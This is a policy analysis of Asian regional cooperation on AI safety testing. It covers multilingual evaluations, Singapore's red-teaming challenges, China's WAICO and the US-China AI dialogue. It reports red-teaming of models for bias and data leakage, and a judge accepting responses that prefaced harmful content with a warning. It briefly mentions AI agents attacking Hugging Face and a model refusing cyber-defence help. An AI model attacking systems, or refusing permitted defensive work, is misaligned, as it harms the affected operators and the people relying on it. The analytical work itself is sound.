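The team also reports faults in the method. In the test behind the table, 62% of outputs were in English although the prompts were in Japanese, so the "Japanese" scores partly measure English responses. The reviewers could also see which model had produced each response and what the AI judge had decided, which may have influenced them. They might have disagreed with the judge more often if they had not known its verdict.

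Over the whole exercise, the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). When they disagreed, the judge had usually accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Most of the scores come from a single run, and few languages had enough reviewers for proper cross-checking.

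The Canadian team found a different kind of error. It translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses partly by Canadian law. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in a T.S. Eliot poem, but that copyright had expired in Canada. The models also rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to half of the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%.

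Reviewers also differed in strictness. The Cantonese reviewer, who followed the guidelines closely, had to accept a response explaining how to make fake videos of a public figure because it included a warning. Reviewers in some other languages rejected similar responses. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. The general finding that safeguards vary by language is therefore fairly reliable, but a gap of a few points between two languages may mean nothing.

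### Singapore's red teaming challenge

Singapore has also worked with a much wider group of countries. In late 2024 its digital agency, IMDA, and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 people from nine countries to attack AI models in English and their own languages. The nine were Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, China, India, Japan and South Korea. A separate online challenge had over 300 participants from seven countries. Japan's six-person delegation included staff from its AI safety institute, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

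IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* names the four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23-8B and Singapore's own SEA-LION. Participants looked for cultural bias that appears in everyday use. Workshops with them beforehand identified the three kinds of bias that most concerned people in each country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that local views also helped decide what counted as harmful.

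The main results were a method that other countries can adapt, a list of biases by country and initial evidence of how far the models reproduce them. The organisers used statistical tools to sort the English material by topic and tone, but people had to read the regional-language material, so the analysis was not equal across languages. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so if a model failed more often in Thai than in Korean, the Thai testers may simply have been more skilful. A challenge of this type is useful for finding new failures, but a fixed set of questions is better for measuring how common they are.

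Singapore repeated the exercise in 2026 with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that this time they tried to make AI applications leak data. A main finding was that a model's helpfulness often creates a security weakness. An IMDA official quoted in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* warned that safeguards that seem strong in English can fail when users change language or script, or use regional slang.

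The 2024 challenge supports starting with a core group of capable states, because one capable host designed it and many countries could join without an institute of their own. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which uses the challenge as a case study, argues that most countries still developing AI could adopt this approach. But the challenge also weakens the case for excluding other states, because experts from Vietnam, Thailand and China contributed from the start, before their countries had met any test of technical capacity.

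### A dialogue between Taiwan, Japan and South Korea

A proposal published in Taiwan News in August 2026 covers a different trio, with Taiwan in place of Singapore. It addresses the collective action problem that discourages each of the three from tightening its AI rules alone. Under a light coordination framework, each would keep its power to regulate but be more confident that the others were adopting similar safeguards.

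Sharing comparable test results and incident reports would give each government more confidence in the others, because it could see what they were doing. An annual meeting at which officials describe their plans would provide little confidence, since plans change.

The proposal has three stages. It would begin with a yearly working-level dialogue that rotates among Taipei, Tokyo and Seoul, with support from industry groups, universities, technical agencies and research centres. Technical working groups would then produce a few shared results, such as standards for advanced models and a way to report serious AI incidents across borders. In the final stage, pairs of partners would run their own projects. Japan and Taiwan would extend their technology partnership to AI evaluation, Japan and South Korea would deepen their existing talks, and Taiwan and South Korea would start with exchanges between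 experts.

Projects between two institutes may well come first instead, because they are easier to arrange than a standard among three governments. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint workshop only two months after the proposal appeared. The proposal also describes the paired projects as building blocks for wider coordination, which is a reason to start with them.

The yearly dialogue would use the semi-official channels that Japan and South Korea already have with Taiwan. Taiwan and South Korea would hold Track 1.5 talks, which officials attend in a private capacity alongside experts, and Track 2 talks, which involve only experts. Japan and South Korea don't need such channels to talk to each other. Participants in semi-official talks can compare test methods or warn one another about a new kind of attack. They cannot commit their governments, so a common standard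 would take effect only if each government adopted it separately.

Chip 4, a semiconductor grouping with a broad geopolitical label, produced little coordination. Meanwhile, Japan and Taiwan deepened their cooperation on chip investment and supply chains despite having no diplomatic relations. The proposal concludes from these cases that partners should choose narrow, practical work and avoid names that suggest an alliance.

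This advice is sensible, though the comparison is imperfect. Companies profit from chip investment, so they have their own reasons to continue it when governments quarrel. Safety testing doesn't bring comparable profits, and it depends more on public budgets and the patience of officials.

Taiwan could begin without waiting for any dialogue. The second round's test questions are public, so Taiwan's evaluation centre could run the Mandarin set on newer models and publish the scores. Partners could then compare methods with Taiwan informally, though this would not give Taiwan a part in designing future tests.

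### How a core could reach ASEAN

Japan already has an official channel for working with Southeast Asia on AI safety. At a summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi highlighted the launch of the Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership, which is meant to address risks from the rapid development of AI, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI*. 72news.ru's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), a Russian article relaying Japan's Kyodo news agency, adds that the partners will exchange information and good practice. Neither report mentions a budget or a list of tasks, so the partnership's practical value is still uncertain.

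Earlier agreements give a better idea of what it might do. In October 2025 Japan proposed an AI Co-Creation Initiative with ASEAN. An outline by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes help with AI strategies and laws, training for AI specialists and cooperation on AI security. In January 2026 the digital ministers of Japan and ASEAN agreed to compare Japan's AI guidelines for business and the Hiroshima code of conduct with ASEAN's guides, so that companies can see where the documents match. The Japanese text, published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also includes a promise of cooperation with ASEAN AI Safe and the ASEAN working group on AI governance.

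At the same meeting, Japan and Cambodia agreed to cooperate on a Khmer language model, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*. Japan's digital minister said many ASEAN countries wanted AI that reflects their languages and does not leave them too dependent on foreign systems. Fulcrum, a Singapore-based analysis site, interprets the term "co-creation" as a promise to treat ASEAN states, several of which have become much richer, as equals.

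Japan has commercial motives too. The Japanese foreign ministry's *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025) says the initiative should give ASEAN states more autonomy in AI, but also help Japanese companies expand and Japan's economy benefit from the region's growth. These aims are compatible up to a point, but if Japan both sells AI systems to a neighbour and trains the officials who test them, those officials may need a second source of advice.

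Singapore could link the states that can test advanced models with the rest of ASEAN. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials, notes that Singapore chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which is also the bloc's contact point on AI for outside partners. Members of the working group, who could carry testing methods from those states to ASEAN, observed Singapore's 2026 red teaming challenge, as did members of the international network.

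A practical first project would be to repeat the second round's test in Thai, Vietnamese and Khmer. Singapore could supply the software, Japan could pay for translators through the new partnership, and South Korea could add its work on agents. ASEAN AI Safe could choose the reviewers and train them. The governments would need only money and access to models, not a new treaty, and they could get that access by using open-weight models.

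### Objections to a small core

The United States did not take part in the network's third round of testing, and Chinese experts joined Singapore's 2024 challenge. This record suggests that a club of two American allies and Singapore is not part of an American bloc, although it can easily look like one. Supporters can also point out that every government that uses a model benefits from knowing whether it leaks passwords.

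The politics around the tests are harder to separate from the rivalry with China. The summit that welcomed the Japan-ASEAN partnership also issued a statement of concern about "economic coercion", according to Anews. A day earlier, the South Korean news agency Newspim reported that Japan was preparing a separate technology initiative with Southeast Asia and Australia, partly because of China's growing competitiveness. On the same day, Thailand's prime minister called for ASEAN to develop an independent AI policy. A core group that presents its work through Singapore and publishes its methods will seem more neutral than one that Japan announces alongside its economic security plans.

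Taiwan's participation could bring direct Chinese pressure. China restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals to Japan after Takaichi suggested that Japan might respond militarily to an attack on Taiwan, according to ABC Color's *Japón y la ASEAN expresan su preocupación por la "coerción económica"* (2026). Relations were still poor a year later. The leaders of Japan and China held no talks around the Manila meetings, and China's premier went home before the ASEAN Plus Three summit, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Cooperation at ASEAN Plus 3 Summit*.

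Those restrictions followed a statement about war, so they do not show how Beijing would respond to a workshop on AI testing. Even so, the safest arrangement is probably to keep the Taiwan dialogue separate from the core group. Japan and South Korea could take part in both and use the same published methods, while Singapore and ASEAN would not have to take a position on Taiwan. The drawback is that Taiwan would remain outside the core group and receive some warnings late or not at all.

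Japan and South Korea may also quarrel again, as they did over chip materials in 2019. If they stopped cooperating directly, each could still work with Singapore, which led the multilingual test with Japan and the data leakage test with South Korea. Testing public models would probably continue during such a dispute, but sharing reports about weaknesses in national computer systems might not.

The objection about latecomers has the best evidence. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each round also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya's role grew from reviewing Kiswahili responses to writing new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran the models, and its tasks were scored with the leaders' tools. Cambodia or Laos could easily end up in the same position, contributing language skills and local knowledge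 to a test whose rules others control.

This matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because the scoring was least reliable in languages whose speakers had the least control over the scoring tools. The study does not show that one caused the other, nor does it show whether institutes chose their roles or had no alternative; Canada, a rich country, did not run models either.

South Korea's experience is more encouraging. It reviewed Korean responses in the multilingual test and ran its own variations in the third round. By June 2026 it was conducting a joint study with Singapore. A latecomer can therefore move from reviewing to running tests in less than two years if it has a large state laboratory. Most ASEAN members have no such laboratory, and even with free software they would still have to pay for engineers and computing power.

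Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. A core could adopt this as a condition from the start. For example, Vietnam could run the Vietnamese test itself with the same settings as everyone else, have its own reviewers decide what counts as fraud, and publish the results. It should also have a vote when the core revises the scoring rules, because those rules determine whether a failure in Vietnamese shows up.

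## The case for including China

Japan, South Korea and Singapore can test many Chinese models without permission, because the developers publish the trained parameters. But they cannot examine a model before its release or make its developer fix the faults they find. People who want China included in regional safety work cite these limits first. Without China becoming a full member of every body, Chinese institutes could join a test, companies could accept fault reports, or officials could exchange warnings.

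### A developer near the frontier

China is the only country in the region with companies that build models close to the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that leading Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing company Artificial Analysis's index with 58 points, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly ahead of two other Chinese models. If the lag stays under a year, abilities that American companies now keep behind safeguards will probably reach downloadable Chinese models by late 2027.

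A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Anyone who has downloaded it can try to remove the safeguards, and a scam centre could run it on its own machines, where no company could see the prompts or close the account. The best time to look for dangerous abilities is therefore before release, when only the developer and the people it invites have access. An agreement among Japan, South Korea, Singapore and American companies would not give anyone that access to models developed in Beijing or Hangzhou.

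The Chinese government has far more power over Chinese AI companies than any neighbour does. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that since 2023 China has required providers of generative AI to assess their systems, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. Officials could use the same procedure to require tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An understanding with Beijing might therefore change Chinese models more than any test in Singapore could, if Chinese officials wanted the change.

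American export controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the best. Chinese developers still train their largest models mainly on Nvidia hardware outside China, and Moonshot has allegedly used such hardware in Southeast Asia. If so, a regional programme without China would have no contact with a company that trains advanced models inside the region.

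Several of the people Graylin met also argued that chip controls harm safety, since a laboratory short of computing power will use less of it for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument is plausible because safety tests compete with training for the same machines.

### Chinese models in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian developers already build on Chinese models. AI Singapore, for example, built several earlier versions of its SEA-LION model on models from Meta and Google, but a version it released in November 2025 uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A weakness in Qwen's safeguards could therefore carry over into a product that users in Thailand or Indonesia may regard as local.

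Demand abroad matters to the Chinese companies too. Graylin reports that they earn little at home from text and general assistants, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from other countries. This gives Southeast Asian customers some influence over them. For example, a company that wants to sell to hospitals in Malaysia has a reason to listen when Malaysian testers find a fault.

American models are not always available as a substitute. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to restrict foreign access, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it whatever the US government decides. Access to future Chinese models is less certain. Graylin and colleagues cite July press reports that Beijing was considering limiting foreign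 access to its most capable models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models.

Chinese models can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When a proprietary American model then refused to help with cyber defence, the defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Kristy Loke, who recounts the episode in the same collection, takes it as evidence that one side's gain in AI is not always the other's loss.

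China's neighbours can find faults without its help. Singapore could run a Thai version of the multilingual test on Qwen now and publish the scores, and AI Singapore could add its own safeguards to SEA-LION. But only Alibaba can repair the base model for everyone who builds on the next version. To get faults repaired there, testers need a named contact at the company and an agreed way to report them, but not a treaty.

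### China's counterpart to a safety institute

A regional programme seeking a Chinese partner would first approach the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Its eight founders are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and CAICT and CCID, two research bodies linked to the industry ministry.

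CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks abroad. Singer and colleagues found that it also advises the government but, unlike the British and American institutes, does not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Its leaders say the government supports it, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though they could not establish the exact relationship. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* is more sceptical and calls it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. On that account, the arrangement may mean that the government had not yet decided on an approach.

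The people involved are among the best reasons for contact. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told the 2024 Shanghai conference that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, seems closely connected to CnAISDA, though she does not appear on its website.

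CnAISDA has become more active since its launch. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University, 2026). Yao named misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks, and the participants discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards. So two of the three institutes in the proposed core are in countries whose experts already attend such meetings.

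For technical work, a foreign institute would have to deal with CnAISDA's members and other specialist bodies. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by an American research group, recommends different ones for different tasks:

- CAICT for evaluation. Its Fangsheng platform checks models for bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality".
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and has published SALAD-Bench, which includes questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
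- TC260, a committee of the national standards body, for safety standards.
- Tsinghua's governance institute and the Beijing Academy for international contacts.

Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works on the most extreme risks, including autonomous agents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai laboratory, working with the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, has also published its own plan for managing severe risks, along with test results.

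These groups have expertise, but none is an independent national tester. Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues' collection, calls the Shanghai laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator. It also builds models, so it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand early access to their systems. A partner could compare methods with the laboratory now, but the laboratory may not be able to get access to DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models.

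### What China's safety rules cover

China's main policy document on these risks is TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later. According to IAPS, it covers risks ranging from bias and misinformation to easier access to biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control. Governments in the region would need to cover a similar range in a joint programme.

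The binding rules have been narrower. IAPS traced the history of a technical standard for testing the output of generative AI. An early draft mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. The original standard had tests for bias, privacy and political content. Officials later began turning it into a more authoritative national standard, and their first draft left out the long-term risks. Work on standards continues, and in May 2026 TC260's safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards with over 350 representatives from more than 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

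Company promises are weaker evidence. Chinese developers made safety commitments through CAICT and renewed them under CnAISDA in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not join the second round. AI Frontiers adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

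Observers at the 2026 Shanghai conference disagreed about how much official thinking has changed. Graylin's contacts near the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as control of information, and he expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress. Triolo thought this was beginning to change. He quotes a leading safety researcher as saying that President Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". A speech is easy to make, so the contents of the new standards will be a better test of whether official thinking has changed.

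The disagreement matters less for regional work than it might seem. Graylin believes Chinese officials would cooperate against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Southeast Asian governments also worry most about misuse, so a programme could begin there and add loss of control if Beijing's priorities shift.

### The founding of WAICO

China has meanwhile built its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. No government formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

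The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), its purpose is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The agreement also commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation". Indonesia's government says the organisation deals with civilian AI, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models or report incidents.

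*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the entertainment site Supercar Blondie, lists all the founders. Its regional totals match AsiaOne's.

| Region | Founding members on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Southeast Asia (5) | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
| Rest of Asia (7) | China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
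| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

Japan, South Korea and the major Western democracies are absent. Kenya is the only founder that also belongs to the international network of safety institutes, which shows that a state can take part in both.

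The day after the signing, Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union and other groups. Guterres told the same meeting that every nation needed "a seat at the table".

CCTV's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more states, including Brunei and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July. This brought the number of ASEAN signatories to seven. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that China had taken the lead in ratifying the agreement and would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on training and practical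 projects for developing countries. Like ASEAN AI Safe, WAICO began with a host and a purpose but no working programme.

### Do the signatures show alignment with Beijing?

Financial Express cites analysts who see WAICO as China's attempt to become a rule-maker and to offer developing countries an alternative to American technology. If membership mainly reflected loyalty to one power, China's closest partners would have signed and America's would have stayed out. Some countries fit this pattern. Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar signed on the first day. The Philippines and Thailand, both American treaty allies, had not signed by the end of July, and neither had Singapore, whose bases American naval ships use.

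But Vietnam signed despite its long maritime dispute with China. Malaysia and Indonesia, which work with both powers, were founders. Thailand has close ties with Beijing but did not join.

The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* instead attributes the different choices to development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships. Training places are worth more to Laos or Cambodia than to Singapore, which can train its own specialists. *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), a statement from Cambodia's state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse, is about digital transformation and international cooperation. This is weak evidence for that explanation, because official statements would avoid the language of geopolitical alignment in any case.

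The choice of signatories is slightly better evidence. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Cambodia its telecommunications minister, and Brunei its minister for transport and infocommunications. These governments seem to have treated WAICO largely as an economic and digital matter. But Laos sent its foreign minister, and Vietnam had the acting head of its embassy in Beijing sign, perhaps out of caution or just for convenience.

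Development needs do not fully explain who signed either. Timor-Leste has some of the greatest needs in the region and did not sign, while Brunei is rich and did. Still, needs explain fairly well why most of the seven joined, and ties to the United States help explain why some others did not. The signatures show that most ASEAN governments are comfortable in a Chinese-led body, but not that they would adopt Chinese safety standards.

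### Neutrality and the cost of exclusion

Seven of ASEAN's eleven members could now belong to both WAICO and a regional safety programme. If that programme barred China, these countries would have to keep two sets of partners apart, and their few specialists would have to attend two sets of meetings. This would be hardest for Malaysia, which hosts ASEAN AI Safe and is a founder of WAICO. Joining even a purely technical programme could then look like choosing between Washington and Beijing, which ASEAN governments have spent decades trying to avoid.

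Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to be a rival that sets standards before the United Nations does, but that in practice it would be a training scheme that complements the UN's plans. He therefore advises outside governments to engage with it rather than boycott it. Japan or South Korea could do this in a modest way by making their test methods compatible with any that WAICO teaches, so that an official in Vientiane does not have to learn two sets.

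Chinese experts also favour a larger role for the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls for a UN-centred system and blames export controls and zero-sum thinking for weakening cooperation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group behind the report, which included staff from Alibaba, Tencent and European universities. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Singapore's foreign minister made a similar comparison at the UN two months later, so there may be more common ground on a global standard than on a regional club.

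Contact can also strengthen the people in China who care about severe risks. Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite strong criticism. Chinese experts saw Britain and the United States announce their AI safety institutes there, and some began to press for a Chinese one. CnAISDA appeared 15 months later. Singer and colleagues argue that the idea spread without a treaty, and that the government supported it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If they are right, people like Yao and Xue can offer their leaders a part in those discussions only if China is invited.

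It is harder to show that exclusion drives Beijing to build rival bodies. China was left out of the international network when it began in 2024, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as a bid for a seat, which is nearly the opposite of building a rival organisation. WAICO's origins predate the network. Guterres called it a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched a few weeks before Bletchley, when China was still welcome at the main Western-led summit. Exclusion may have made a separate organisation more attractive, but including China would probably not have prevented it.

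### What China offered ASEAN in November 2026

China and ASEAN named 2027 their Year of AI cooperation at their summit in Manila on 16 November 2026. Premier Li Qiang also offered "AI plus" cooperation, China's term for using AI across the economy. *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that an upgraded free trade agreement would take effect on 1 December. The summit's published documents dealt with the wider partnership, energy and forestry.

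Almost all of this is commercial. Li described AI cooperation as an engine for regional economic development. The newspaper's examples of existing projects are a bilingual system for detecting disease early on the border with Vietnam, and a platform in Laos and Cambodia that uses satellite images and drones to improve crops. Both could do a lot of good, but neither involves testing whether AI systems are safe. ASEAN leaders did list AI and the fight against transnational crime among areas for closer cooperation, and work on AI-assisted scams would fit under both.

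Earlier offers had a little more safety content. *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative* (Anuar, 2025) reports that in Shanghai in July 2025, Kao, ASEAN's secretary-general, welcomed a China-ASEAN AI Centre meant to support responsible use of AI in the region. "Responsible use" could include testing, but it could equally mean advice on buying software. Kao also praised a digital academy that offers training and tools to small firms and underserved communities.

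Global Times also quotes Xu Liping, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who expects governance to become a main area of China-ASEAN cooperation and would begin with training and exchanges. ASEAN could take up that suggestion by asking for some of Xi's 5,000 training places to go to model evaluators, and for Chinese developers to publish safety scores in Thai, Vietnamese and Khmer and each name a contact for fault reports. Singapore, as ASEAN's next chair, could draft these requests. China's answers would also show how much safety work it is prepared to include in a programme designed for trade.

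### The US-China dialogue

The argument that nobody can work with Beijing on AI safety became much weaker in September 2026. On 25 September, after President Donald Trump's summit with Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November.

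The announcement was itself a small advance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September meeting, noted that Beijing had presented the planned dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no statement of its own. It predicted that mistrust over access, verification and relative advantage would make the talks difficult. The more immediate obstacle might be administrative, because neither country has a mature system for governing frontier AI and many agencies have overlapping powers.

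Progress since then seems slow. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal blog that summarises official briefings, reports that in November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called technical talks with China a work in progress. On the Chinese side, the people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but did not trust the United States to keep an agreement. He points out that in 1972 Washington and Moscow signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea, although both expected to remain adversaries.

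Tokyo and Seoul now have little basis for treating all contact with Beijing on AI safety as disloyal to the United States. They could cite Washington's example and propose a similar incident channel. Japan's dispute with China would still make this difficult, and an agreement to talk does not show that either side will share test results or admit to a serious failure.

The dialogue also gives the region a reason to seek its own contact with Beijing. The incident channel links Washington and Beijing, and neither has publicly promised to pass warnings on to Hanoi or Jakarta. If an agent built on a Chinese model began breaking into hospital systems in Southeast Asia, officials there would need to reach the developer within hours, but under present arrangements Washington could hear about it first.

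## The case for leaving China out or limiting its role

A government can accept that China matters to AI safety and still not want Chinese officials to take part in joint work on it. People who hold this view argue that safety work produces dangerous knowledge. Testing whether a model can break into a power company requires building much of what an attacker would need, and a ministry that reports an incident has to admit which of its systems failed. Governments can't take such information back once they have shared it, and Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines have particular reason to fear that China would use it against them. They might also gain little from including China, because anyone can already test its open-weight models.

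This view has two versions. Under full exclusion, no Chinese ministry, company or university would take part in the body's work, and members would promise not to pass on unpublished results. Under a limited role, Chinese participants would join some of the work without a vote or access to sensitive material. A government could accept every security argument against China and still prefer a limited role to full exclusion, because the danger of sharing attack methods doesn't justify keeping a Tsinghua professor out of a meeting about scams.

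### Security risks of joint testing

Testers who measure a model's hacking ability connect it to software tools, let it retry after failures, and adjust their instructions until it performs as well as it can. The same set-up would make a real attack more effective, and a military cyber unit could use a comparison of several models to choose one. In a 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on the international network, Adan and colleagues expect institutes to be reluctant to share such elicitation techniques if rivals might use them. They suggest that methods for national security tests may be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

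Those who favour inclusion can reply that China already has capable testers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published test questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so Beijing would learn little from basic tests. This argument is convincing for exercises like the network's multilingual test, whose questions are public, but much less so for work on weaknesses in a particular country's computer systems, or for elicitation, where a technique that gets more out of one model may work on others.

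But a rule based on intelligence sharing would also deny most ASEAN states access to the most dangerous material. A regional body therefore needs to control who sees what, even if China never joins.

### Political content in shared standards

China's technical standard for generative AI includes tests for political content. A tester who followed Chinese rules would probably mark a model's accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as unsafe, while a tester in Taipei might mark a refusal to give one as a failure. If each government decided for itself how to mark such answers, nobody could compare the scores. If a shared standard favoured refusal, countries with few specialists might copy it and import Chinese censorship with it.

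The simplest way to keep censorship out of a regional standard is to exclude political content from it. The multilingual test included Mandarin without requiring a common view of Chinese politics. Excluding China would not keep censorship out anyway, because Vietnam, which would belong to any ASEAN-based body, has broad prohibitions in its own AI law.

This answer works well for tests on fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, but less well for a general standard on harmful content or disinformation, where members must decide which political claims are false. A written list of permitted subjects would help, but members would have to defend it at every revision.

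### China's weight in a small body

China's economy is larger than those of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and all the ASEAN states combined. A regional safety body will probably have little money, so one rich donor could decide in practice which courses it runs and which tests it pays for. China has also shown that it likes to lead. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

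Giving China a veto could do more damage than accepting its funding. If the body worked by consensus, Chinese officials could delay the release of a result that embarrassed Alibaba, or keep a test of Chinese models off the work plan.

The United States would pose a similar problem. In a talk at the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that American-led systems must become "the global default". Partners could protect themselves from both powers by capping each donor's share of the budget and letting the institutes that run a test publish the results without anyone's approval. These rules would solve most of the problem, but they would need China's consent if it were a founding member. The other governments would do better to adopt them first and invite China afterwards.

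### Disputes with Japan and in the South China Sea

Officials are likely to speak less frankly in front of a government that might punish their own. Japan's dispute with China is the clearest recent example. Prime Minister Takaichi and President Xi agreed to pursue stable relations when they met on 31 October 2025, but on 7 November she said in parliament that Japan might use force if a Chinese move against Taiwan put Japan's own survival at risk (Hindustan Times, *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*, 2026). Earlier prime ministers had been reluctant to discuss this in public.

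Within two weeks China had demanded a retraction, warned its citizens against visiting Japan and signalled that it would renew its ban on Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to Japanese military users. On 24 February it extended the ban to 20 named Japanese organisations, including units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and placed another 20 under closer scrutiny.

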